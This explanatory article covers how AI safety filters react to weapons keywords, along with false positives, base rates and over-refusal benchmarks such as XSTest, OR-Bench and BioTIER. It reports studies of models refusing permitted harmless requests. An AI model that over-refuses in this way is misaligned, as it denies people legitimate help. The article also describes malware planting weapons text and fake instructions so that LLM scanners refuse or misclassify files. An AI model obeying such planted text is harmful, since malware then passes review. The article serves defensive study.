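# Why weapons keywords trigger automated classifiers, and how added weapons text changes their verdicts

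## What are these filters, and what counts as a verdict?

In 2026, researchers at the security company ESET examined a malicious script that a Russia-aligned hacking group had used against a target in Ukraine, and found that it contained a comment about building a nuclear weapon. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so this one didn't affect what the script did. ESET believes the group wanted a language model inspecting the file to refuse to continue when it reached the comment, leaving the malicious code unexamined.

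ESET does not report that any scanner actually stopped, so the script is evidence only of intent. That intent makes sense only in light of automated content filters, which are programs that decide, without a person reading the text, whether it may pass. Operators of e-mail services and forums have used such filters against spam and abuse for decades. Developers of large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now use them to keep their models from helping anyone build weapons, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones.

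Much harmless writing shares words with the writing these filters are meant to stop. Arms-control reports mention warheads and veterinary manuals mention anthrax, so filters block some harmless text by mistake. Since 2026, malware authors have tried to exploit this sensitivity to weapons terms in LLM scanners, which are security tools that send files to a large language model to be classified as malicious or not.

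### Four kinds of filter

The simplest kind is the keyword filter, a rule that flags any text containing a listed word or phrase. It returns a yes or no, usually with the match. An operator can apply the filter to the user's message before it reaches the model, to the model's reply, or to both. Keyword filters are fast and need little computing power, and anyone can see why a text triggered one. But they don't take into account what the rest of the text is about.

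A statistical classifier ("classifier" from here on) is a trained model that scores how strongly a text appears to belong to a category, such as "weapons-related". Its developers collect texts that people have labelled as inside or outside the category, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The simplest designs learn a weight for each word and base a text's score on the sum of its words' weights. Newer designs use a neural network that also takes account of word order and neighbouring words. In both cases the output is a number, often between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged.

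Classifiers commonly check both the input and the output of a language model. In the Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft runs the prompt (what the user sends) and the completion (what the model writes back) through several classification models that look for specific categories of harmful content. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has built safety classifiers into its recent models. Its guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, lists the policy areas that can trigger them, including "bio" for biological harm and "cyber" for harm such as malware and exploit development. The guide warns that beneficial life-science work and benign security work can trigger them too. A classifier can end a reply before the model writes anything or partway through, and Anthropic tells programmers to discard any partial reply.

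A guard model is a language model whose developers have trained it to label text instead of conversing. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is an early example. A guard model receives the text and a written list of forbidden categories, then outputs a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", with any category that applies. Like a classifier, it can check what goes into the main model or what comes out. Because it processes whole sentences and a plain-language policy, it can in principle do better than a classifier that adds up word weights at telling a history lesson from a request for instructions. But it costs more to run, and because it is itself a language model that processes text from strangers, planted text may mislead it as well.

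Developers also train the main model to decline certain requests. This trained refusal involves no separate program. The model's input includes the operator's instructions, the user's question and any attached file. Its refusal is ordinary prose, typically an apology with a short explanation. The operator sees no score and has no setting to adjust. Because the model's word selection is partly random, the same request can be refused on one attempt and answered on the next.

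The term "safety filter" means any layer that blocks or stops a language model's work because of content. It covers classifiers, guard models, keyword rules and the model's own refusals. Anthropic tells programmers that a block by a classifier is distinct from a refusal by the model itself, though the two may look much the same to a user.

### Thresholds and the two errors

A filter flags a text when the classifier's score for it is above a set threshold. The threshold determines which harmless texts the filter flags (false positives) and which harmful texts it misses (false negatives).

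| | The filter flags the text | The filter lets the text pass |
|---|---|---|
| The text is harmful | Correct flag | False negative |
| The text is harmless | False positive | Correct pass |

Moving a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a weapons classifier gives 0.95 to an open request for bomb-making instructions, 0.70 to a historian's essay on the Manhattan Project, 0.55 to a vaguely worded dangerous request, and 0.05 to a soup recipe. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter catches both dangerous requests but also flags the essay. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lets the essay through, but also the vague request. No threshold sorts all four texts correctly, because the essay scores higher than one of the dangerous requests. To reduce both kinds of error, the developers need a classifier that ranks the texts better.

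Operators balance false positives against false negatives according to how much harm each would do them. A company that fears a single catastrophic answer will accept more false positives than one whose customers are biologists. Language models trained to refuse can make the same two errors, although they have no visible threshold. A model's refusal of a harmless request is usually called over-refusal.

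### Is the file malicious, or is the content forbidden?

So far "flag" has meant a judgement on subject matter, but malware scanning is meant to establish whether a file is malicious. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security group Cisco Talos, describes the usual arrangement. A pipeline extracts text from a suspicious file and submits it to a language model, which returns a verdict or answers an analyst's question about what some piece of the code does. The safety filter around the same model separately determines whether the content is forbidden.

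Neither a flag nor a pass from the safety filter shows whether a file is malicious. A program that steals passwords may contain no words that a weapons filter would flag. A harmless file may be full of weapons phrases because it belongs to the test suite of a content filter.

The same gap appears outside malware. In *Exploiting Thoughtcrime in LLMs* (2026), a blogger describes asking Claude to summarise and explain his own article, a harmless piece about the limitations of language models that touched on mass killing. Two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, both failed to do so. Instead of a summary, he received a notice that the safeguards had flagged his message. This is one person's trial with one article, so it cannot show how often this happens.

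In malware work the two judgements are partly related, because Anthropic's "cyber" category covers malware, which an LLM scanner has to read. A scanner may therefore meet a refusal because a file contains dangerous code, because somebody has planted weapons text in it, or because a classifier has misjudged ordinary security work. The category attached to a refusal may help to separate these explanations, though Anthropic notes that some refusals map to no named category. A refusal may reasonably raise an analyst's suspicion, but it does not establish that the file is malicious.

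A scan can therefore end in four ways.

| Outcome | What happened | What the operator has learned about the file |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The model finished its analysis and reported nothing malicious | Probably harmless, as far as the model is reliable |
| Malicious | The model finished its analysis and reported malicious code | Probably harmful, as far as the model is reliable |
| Refused | A safety filter stopped the work | Something in the material set off a filter; whether the file is malicious remains open |
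| Error | The work failed for a technical reason, such as a lost connection | Nothing |

Only "benign" and "malicious" are verdicts. "Refused" and "error" both mean there is no verdict. An error such as a lost connection usually has nothing to do with the file, but a refusal depends on the content, part of which the file's author controls.

The four are harder to tell apart in practice than the table suggests, because suppliers report refusals in incompatible ways. With Claude, a classifier's refusal comes back with status code 200, the standard web code for a successful request, and a field in the response gives "refusal" as the reason the output stopped. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* cautions that monitoring based only on error rates will miss these refusals. In a batch of requests, a refused one appears among the results marked as succeeded. When the model itself declines, the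 refusal is a standard text response, which a carelessly written program could store as an analysis. Requests that fail Anthropic's checks on input or copyright return a code in the 400 range, which signals a faulty request.

Microsoft's Azure service reports content blocks as error 400, the code Anthropic uses for faulty requests. Rota (2026) complained on Microsoft's support forum that Azure was blocking safe requests with this error. A Microsoft moderator replied that the error came from the built-in content filter, which checks every request before the model responds. Anthropic reports a filter's refusal as a success, so a scanner that sorts its results by status code alone would record a refusal from Claude as a completed scan and a refusal from Azure as a technical fault.

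The filter can also fail, so a reply without a flag may not have been examined. Microsoft advises developers to check whether the filter cut the output short and, separately, whether the filter's result contains an error.

### Planted instructions and missing verdicts

In prompt injection, a model treats text in the material it is given as an instruction. This is possible because a model analysing a file receives the analyst's question and the file's contents together. Fetterman explains that a model that does not strictly separate the two can mistake a sentence in the file that resembles an instruction for a legitimate one. One malicious script in his survey begins with a note to AI systems saying that the file is harmless and needs no analysis.

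Some filters look for instructions rather than topics. Microsoft's *Content filtering* defines a "prompt attack" as a user's attempt to get around the system's rules, for example by replacing the role the operator assigned to the model. In the malware case, however, the user is an honest analyst, and the file's author wrote the hostile text.

ESET describes the nuclear comment as a very simple attempt at prompt injection. That description fits if the model takes the planted request for a real one and declines it. It fits less well if a separate classifier reacts to the subject matter, because then no model has followed or misread an instruction. The term refusal-triggering text covers both cases, since it means text planted in a document so that a safety filter at any layer stops the model from reading the document. Attackers can also combine prompt injection with refusal-triggering text.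 Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis of a malicious program that opened with fake system instructions and policy-triggering content in a single comment. The analysts expected that in weakly built pipelines this could cause a refusal, confuse the model or lead to a premature classification.

These effects lead to different outcomes among the four in the table. *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, the security company Zscaler's account of a long series of attacks on software packages, distinguishes a false-clean verdict from a safety refusal. In a false-clean verdict, the model follows a planted instruction and reports the file as safe. In a safety refusal, the model returns no verdict. Zscaler treats the two as equivalent in practice, since the malicious package passes review either way. But an operator can find a refusal if the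 software records it, whereas a false-clean verdict looks exactly like a true one.

Whether the package passes after a refusal depends on the software around the model. A check is fail-open if it lets an item through when the check does not finish, and fail-closed if it holds the item back. Programmers can make a scanner fail-open without meaning to. If the only rule is to block a file when the model reports malicious code, a refusal lets the file through because it contains no such report. Zscaler lists the detection outcome of a safety refusal as "No verdict, treated as a pass".

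In this arrangement, a false positive from the safety filter causes a false negative in the malware scanner. The analyst is not trying to build a nuclear weapon, so the filter has blocked a legitimate task. The scanner then receives no verdict and lets the malware through. A fail-closed rule would hold the malicious file back. If comments in a physicist's reactor simulation set off the same filter, the rule would also hold that file back until a person or another system had examined it.

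## Why do words such as "nuclear" or "anthrax" raise the alarm in harmless text?

A text containing "anthrax" is more likely to concern biological weapons than a text without it, so a filter that reacts to the word catches many dangerous texts with very little computation. It also flags harmless texts that contain the word, such as veterinary manuals. The simplest filters only check for such words, and much larger models that process whole sentences still partly react to the words themselves.

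### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A person who writes a threat uses its words, while a journalist who quotes the threat in a court report only mentions them. A keyword filter treats the threat and the quotation the same way because it compares only letters, which are the same in both.

A filter with "anthrax" on its list returns the same match for a threatening letter, a news report quoting that letter, a vet's note about a dead cow and a listing for a concert by the metal band Anthrax. Only the news report strictly mentions the word rather than using it. The vet uses the word in its ordinary sense for a harmless purpose, and the concert listing uses it as a name. An operator can write exceptions for the band and for veterinary notes, but someone has to foresee each exception.

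The same confusion affects hate speech moderation. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) examines cases where people repeat hateful remarks to object to them. Systems that can't tell this from hate speech censor the objection too. The paper also warns about the opposite mistake, because harmful content could spread in the form of counterspeech. A weapons filter that passed everything inside quotation marks would have the same weakness.

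### Adding up word weights

The simplest classifiers, which add up word weights, are called linear. The sum starts from a fixed number, and the classifier converts the total into a probability. The total is the log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability that the text is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless:

log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here b is the starting value, each w is the weight of one word, and each x is 1 if the text contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. If z stands for the log-odds, the probability is:

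p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In this invented example, a classifier starts at log-odds of −6, adds 2.5 for "nuclear" and 3 for "weapon", subtracts 1 for "museum", and ignores every other word. A visitor guide reads "The museum displays a nuclear weapon." Its log-odds are −6 + 2.5 + 3 − 1 = −1.5, which gives a 0.18 probability that the text is harmful. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would pass the guide, but one with a threshold of 0.1 would flag it.

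| Weighted words in the text | Log-odds | Probability | Result at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0.002 | Pass |
| "nuclear", "museum" | −4.5 | 0.01 | Pass |
| "nuclear" | −3.5 | 0.03 | Pass |
| "nuclear", "weapon", "museum" | −1.5 | 0.18 | Flag |
| "nuclear", "weapon" | −0.5 | 0.38 | Flag |

Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds. "Weapon" multiplies them by about 20 whether it appears in a threat or a visitor guide, and "museum" divides them by about 2.7. The scheme cannot account for "weapon" meaning something different next to "museum", and it ignores word order. A question about how to steal the museum's nuclear weapon would also score 0.18, unless "steal" had its own weight.

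### Where the weights come from

Training on labelled examples gives a word a high weight if it occurs much more often in the harmful examples than in the harmless ones.

A training collection might contain 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, with "anthrax" in 90 of the harmful texts and 10 of the harmless ones. A classifier trained on this word alone would give it a weight of about 2.3, the difference between the log-odds of harm for texts with the word (the logarithm of 90/10, or 2.2) and for texts without it (the logarithm of 910/990, or −0.1). If the developers replaced 80 of the harmless texts that lack the word with farm bulletins about anthrax in cattle, the word would occur in 90 texts of each kind. Retraining would then give it a weight of zero, because the weight depends on how often the word occurs in harmful and harmless training texts, not on how deadly the disease is.

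In real safety datasets, dangerous vocabulary tends to be concentrated in the harmful examples, because the people who assemble them look for dangerous requests and often take their harmless examples from everyday questions. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, give "vulnerability" and "exploit" as words that are frequent in safety datasets but also have legitimate uses. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an openly available guard model, lists "chlorine gas" and "firearm" among the terms that can cause false alarms.

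Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature, here a word such as "anthrax", that predicts the label in its training data but doesn't itself make a text harmful. The shortcut gives the right answer for most training examples, so the developers may not notice it until the model flags a harmless text, like a vet's question about the disease.

### Why larger models keep the habit

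A neural classifier represents each word using the words around it, so its internal representation of "weapon" differs between a museum guide and a bomb-making request. It could in principle learn to treat the two uses differently, but training doesn't necessarily push it to do so.

A classifier can come to rely on alarming words because of how training corrects it. With the usual error measure, the correction from each example is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and the true label. If the model gives a harmful text a 0.5 probability of being harmful, the gap is 0.5. At 0.99, the gap is 0.01 and the correction is fifty times smaller. Once a few alarming words are enough to bring nearly every harmful example to 0.99, the model gets very little further correction from which to learn about intent. Liu and Sun's team call this gradient starvation, and add that training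 generally favours simple features over complicated ones.

Liu and colleagues also followed one model through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good responses. During the first 40 steps, the model appeared to tie its safe responses to the formatting around a request. Between steps 40 and 100, it refused more and more harmless requests even though its rewards were already close to the maximum. They interpret this as a growing reliance on sensitive words. After that, the training signal faded. The curves fit their explanation, but a rise in refusals alone doesn't show that vocabulary was the cause.

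Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested more directly how such associations form. They removed the harmful part from harmful training requests, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without its safety training refused 3.63% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of the cleaned-up requests. When the training also included ordinary harmless examples, it still refused 71.37%.

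The 100% figure is weak evidence about particular words, because a model trained only to refuse may refuse anything. The results from mixed training are more informative. Refusals fell from 71.37% to 45.38% as the experimenters reworded the harmless requests to resemble the training data less, so similar wording did contribute to refusals. But Xue and colleagues also report that the model trained with general harmless data refused 95.75% of a set of grade-school maths problems. Dangerous vocabulary cannot explain that, so some of the refusals they measured must come from a general readiness to refuse.

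Their result also shows that a harmless phrase can become a trigger if it appeared in dangerous requests in the training data. The cleaned-up requests contained no dangerous terms, only the harmless parts of dangerous requests, such as asking for help making a video. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which stronger safety training that makes a model reject more toxic prompts may also make it reject more prompts that merely look like them.

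Classifiers built for moderation make similar mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports a manual check of one classifier's errors, which found that it flagged harmless prompts for figurative uses of words such as "charge" and "punish" and confused mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm. Some of the apparent errors, however, came from doubtful labels in the test data.

In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a classifier had to write down what the user wanted before giving its verdict. After ordinary fine-tuning, it often described a harmless purpose correctly but still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of alarming words.

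### Testing the explanation with matched sentences

Researchers have tested in two ways whether filters react to words and not to meaning. They have changed a text's meaning while keeping its words, which should leave such a filter's verdict the same, and they have changed a word while keeping the meaning, which should change the verdict.

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. Some use a dangerous word figuratively, some ask for a definition or a historical fact, and some place violence in a video game. The researchers also wrote 200 unsafe counterparts by changing the safe questions as little as possible. For example, they changed "kill a Python process", which means to stop a running computer program, to "kill a person". Three of them then sorted the models' answers by hand into full refusals, partial refusals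 and full compliance.

Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on the 25 questions that use violent words in safe settings, such as one about building a weapon in Minecraft, and fully refused 24 of them. It also fully refused 32% of the questions about historical events. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions, mostly ones about the private details of fictional characters. A Mistral model without safety instructions fully refused only 0.8% of the safe questions, but it complied with most of the unsafe ones.

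Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to certain words. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts during Llama 2's safety training, but could not check this because Meta had not published the data. Two of their results limit this explanation. Llama 2 fully refused 99.5% of the unsafe questions but 38% of the safe ones, so it did respond to the difference in meaning much of the time. And when the researchers removed the standing instructions, the same model fully refused only 14% of the same safe questions, so the refusals did not depend on the words alone.

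Those models are now three years old. In 2026, Liu and Sun's team ran a harsher version of the test, with 150 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones that contained the same sensitive words. The safety-trained model refused 98.67% of the harmful requests and 94.67% of the harmless ones, so intent hardly affected whether it refused. After training designed to weaken the model's reliance on those words, refusals of the harmless requests fell to 32.67%, which shows that the words didn't make refusal inevitable.

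These pairs are close to a worst case, because each harmless request had to contain alarming words from a harmful one. The team made harmful requests harmless by giving them purposes such as academic study or security auditing, which anyone with bad intentions can also claim. Some refusals that count as errors in this test might therefore be deliberate caution in another setting.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, gave eight openly available models harmless prompts that the models tended to refuse, then replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that had little influence changed refusals by at most 2 points. In a separate experiment, adding one harm-related word unrelated to the request raised refusals in all eight models, by 10 to 49 points.

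This is good evidence that individual words matter independently of the request, but it doesn't prove that the models ignore meaning. In one added-word experiment, the model treated the extra word as part of the request in 98.6% of the refusals. In those cases it misinterpreted an odd sentence rather than just reacting to a string of letters. The study also relied on other language models to judge whether a synonym preserved the meaning, and it covered only English prompts and models of up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

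Zhang and colleagues ranked more than 71,000 words by their effect on a signal associated with refusal inside one model, Qwen3.5-4B. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime ranked above weapons terms. "Bomb" ranked above 97% of the vocabulary in tests on harmless prompts that the model already tended to refuse, but above only 70% in tests on prompts that it normally answered. Although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models tested, the rankings differed considerably between models, so an operator cannot use one model's sensitive words as a guide to another's.

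### Trigger words in detectors of prompt injection

Filters that look for planted instructions show the same bias, triggered by words such as "ignore". In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) compared word frequencies in attacks and in harmless text, and selected the words that were much more prominent in the attacks. A language model and three human evaluators then removed irrelevant words from the list. Li and Liu used the remaining words to build NotInject, a set of 339 harmless texts divided equally among those with one, two and three trigger words.

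The table gives some of their results. All figures are the share of texts that a detector classified correctly.

| Detector | Other harmless text | Harmless text with trigger words | Actual attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 26.82% | 0.88% | 97.10% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 86.20% | 56.64% | 48.60% |
| LakeraGuard | 90.89% | 87.61% | 53.19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95.18% | 99.71% | 28.28% |
| InjecGuard | 85.74% | 87.32% | 77.39% |

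PromptGuard has the most extreme score, but it also misclassified nearly three quarters of the other harmless text, so trigger words explain only part of its failure. ProtectAIv2 shows their effect more clearly, because it handled other harmless text fairly well and its score fell by about 30 percentage points when trigger words were present. Llama Guard 3 passed nearly all the harmless text but missed most of the attacks. Li and Liu trained their own detector, InjecGuard, to reduce the bias.

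The two harmless collections come from different sources, so they may differ in more than their trigger words. In a second test, Li and Liu avoided this problem by giving an early version of their detector every item in its vocabulary, one at a time. A lone word cannot carry out an attack, so whenever the detector flagged one, it was reacting to the word itself. They used the flagged words to generate harmless examples for retraining.

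Newer guard models do much better on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the texts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.54%, but each group has only 113 texts, so that is an increase from no errors to four. ShieldGemma and the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, made no errors in any group. The increases for Granite and Qwen3Guard would be expected if several weak signals add up, as they do in a linear classifier, but ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard show that a guard model needn't behave this way.

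A classifier's size doesn't seem to be decisive either. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a small classifier outperformed the far larger Llama Guard 2 and 3 on XSTest. The small classifier scored 92.91 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. Röttger and his co-authors caution that a high score on XSTest doesn't establish that a model handles other questions equally well.

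### What happens inside a model that refuses harmless text

When a model refuses a harmless request, it may have represented the request as harmful, or it may have represented it as harmless and refused anyway. Researchers can investigate which happened by examining the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes at each position in its input.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the internal states of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, both at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole input, after the formatting marks that follow the request. At the end of the request, the states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while at the end of the input they grouped mainly by whether the model went on to refuse.

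When the models wrongly refused harmless XSTest questions, their states resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for refused requests at the second. On average, the models had represented these questions as harmless but refused them anyway. Using only the states from the first position, the researchers correctly classified between 78.5% and 100% of the questions as harmless, depending on the model. Llama Guard 3 correctly classified between 50% and 84.4% of the same questions.

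This finding fits earlier observations of model outputs. Röttger's group found that Llama 2 mostly identified the safe setting of a question about a video game but still declined to answer. The classifier in *Paved with True Intents* output correct descriptions of harmless purposes but gave the wrong label. In such cases, the shortcut occurs between the assessment of the text and the resulting action. But Zhao and colleagues studied small models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody outside the companies that run closed commercial models can repeat the measurement on them.

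Zhang's team found that harm-related words differed from one another at the point where Qwen3.5-4B processed them, but by the start of the reply most of them had shifted the model's internal state in much the same way. Among the 24 words tested, "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade" fitted this pattern least and had the weakest effect on refusal. The model did not give harm-related words more attention (the mechanism that lets one position in a text draw on others) than neutral words. Most of the shift came from processing in later layers. Li and Liu, by contrast, found that ProtectAIv2 concentrated its attention heavily on the word "ignore" in a harmless sentence. So two systems can react to a word in the same way through different internal processes.

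These findings don't establish where the internal signal comes from. The experiments by Xue's and Liu's groups suggest that safety training creates or strengthens the association, but Zhang and her co-authors state that their study does not test whether it does.

### Why developers set thresholds low

Developers who fear a single catastrophic answer have a reason to set the threshold low, and how low depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that missing a harmful text costs M and flagging a harmless one costs F. If p is the probability that a text is harmful, passing it has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is cheaper whenever

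p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 0.1, which flagged the museum guide. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the best threshold is 0.001. The invented classifier above gives 0.002 to a text with none of its weighted words, so at that threshold it would flag a soup recipe. Developers who fear a catastrophe therefore can't set the threshold only by how bad a miss would be. The calculation also assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, but a classifier that learned a shortcut gives inflated scores to harmless texts that contain weapons words.

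*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) compares two ways of choosing the threshold. The first maximises the sum of the share of harmful texts flagged and the share of harmless texts passed, giving both equal weight. The second, which the paper calls pessimistic, sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful text, so that the filter misses none of them. A single vaguely worded threat can therefore lower the threshold for every text. In the earlier example of the historian's essay on the Manhattan Project, this rule would set the threshold at 0.55, the score of the vague request, and flag the essay, which scored 0.70. The filter may still miss harmful texts that the developers don't already have.

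Not every weapons classifier errs toward flagging harmless text. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which supplied a list of risk indicators, developed one to separate concerning conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In tests, it caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and produced no false positives, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Its errors were all misses, whereas a very low threshold would mainly produce false positives. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the tests used just over 300 prompts, all synthetic. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in a hundred could produce no false positives in a test of that size.

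The argument for low thresholds depends on false alarms doing little harm. Röttger's group argue that unnecessary refusals make a chatbot less useful but do not obviously cause harm, so it can be reasonable to tolerate some in exchange for fewer dangerous answers. A historian whose question is refused can rephrase it or look elsewhere. In a malware scanner that fails open, the same false alarm lets a file through unexamined, and that file may infect a computer. A threshold that suits a chatbot can therefore be wrong for a scanner that uses the same model.

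## How often are harmless texts flagged, and how often do dangerous ones lack the words?

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and its filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On average, the filter raises 9.5 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the developers cut the false-positive rate to 0.01%, about 100 false flags remain, and the share of correct flags rises to about 9%.

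Most of the flags are wrong because the base rate, the share of all requests that really are dangerous, is only 1 in 100,000. If b is the base rate, s is the share of dangerous requests that the filter catches and f is its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

| Dangerous requests per million | Share caught | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
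|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 95% | 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |

Catching every dangerous request barely changes the result, because false flags still outnumber correct ones by a hundred to one. Reducing false positives helps much more, and so does a higher base rate. A filter whose flags are almost always wrong for the general public could be right half the time among accounts that investigators already suspect.

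In the first row of the table, a flag raises the probability that a request is dangerous from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 106. That may justify a closer look, but an operator who banned every flagged user would ban about 105 innocent people for each dangerous one. Reviewing all 1,010 flags by hand would take 84 hours at five minutes each, and a reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may also dismiss the real one.

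Laboratory tests can give a different impression because they often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless texts. On a test with 500 of each, the same filter would raise 475 correct flags and, on average, half a false one, so 99.9% of its flags would be right. Even if a filter raises no false flags on n harmless texts, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Developers who want to claim a rate of 0.01% therefore need to test about 30,000 harmless texts with no false flags.

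### Over-refusal in current models

Tests of over-refusal usually consist of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Their refusal rates can therefore be far higher than the false-positive rate in ordinary traffic and shouldn't be used as f in the formula above.

OR-Bench, a large collection of such requests from 2024, has about 80,000 prompts in ten categories. Its developers tested 32 models and found that those that blocked more toxic prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. A smaller version in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* uses 150 harmless but sensitive prompts and 150 toxic ones for each model. It counts refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, so, like a keyword filter, it could misclassify a reply that apologises and then answers. The lab's catalogue marks XSTest, the older set by Röttger and colleagues, as saturated, meaning that models score too close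 to the maximum to be told apart.

In December 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a set of five evaluations that includes an adapted version of OR-Bench. *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists the others as FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The company developed AA-Safety-Adversarial itself to test whether models still refuse when users try common ways of getting around refusals. FORTRESS-AA derives from a Scale Labs benchmark that pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one, and its subjects include CBRN weapons.

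The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. But models can earn the same score in very different ways. If refusals counted double in an ordinary average (an invented example), a model that refused every harmful request and answered 40% of the harmless ones would score 80, the same as a model that refused 70% of the harmful requests and answered all the harmless ones. A biologist choosing between them would need to see both rates.

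Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own interfaces, with any safety classifiers in place. It runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without such classifiers, so its results compare complete services with models alone. The index also starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so a high score is little evidence of how a model responds to a virologist's questions.

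BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests those harder cases. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them for general users and answer the other 144, which range from ordinary biology to harmless questions about risky subjects. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put each prompt to 52 models ten times. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models.

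The table's figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which reports repeated runs in October and November.

| Model | Harmless prompts answered | Hazardous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 98–100% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.5, May | 98–100% | 67.2% |
| Grok 4.7, early November | 97–99% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 95.5% |
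| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.3% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 29 October | 37.3% | about 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 5 November | 56.7% | about 99% |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* called over-refusal "a minority failure mode" in its summary of the original study. That description still fits most models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 models tested answered at least 97.2% of the harmless prompts. But Opus 5.5 refused more than 60% of these prompts in late October, a far higher rate than any model in the original study.

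Marshall's team found that most of the harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were close to the boundary of risk. These included general questions about virology, biosafety or biological weapons. The team concludes that the safeguards are too strict near the boundary but do not restrict biology in general. This reading is reasonable, though people who work on dangerous pathogens ask questions near that boundary every day.

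The results for Opus 5.5 also suggest that developers can reduce over-refusal without letting through more of the dangerous requests. Within a week, the share of harmless prompts the model answered rose by 19 percentage points, while its refusals of hazardous ones barely changed. SecureBio traces the difference to API-level blocks (the API is the interface through which programs use the model), so Anthropic had probably adjusted a filter around the model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro instead improved on hazardous prompts, refusing 45.5% of them in May and 73.5% in July, with almost no change in its answers to harmless ones. None of its refusals came from the API in May, but nearly all did in July.

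In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence gave 19 models 47 sets of three requests. The requests in each set describe the same task and differ only in the biological target. One typical task asks for a plan to design a protein that binds to another protein, which comes from a human in one version, from a serious pathogen in another, and from a pathogen or toxin under strict legal controls in the third. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

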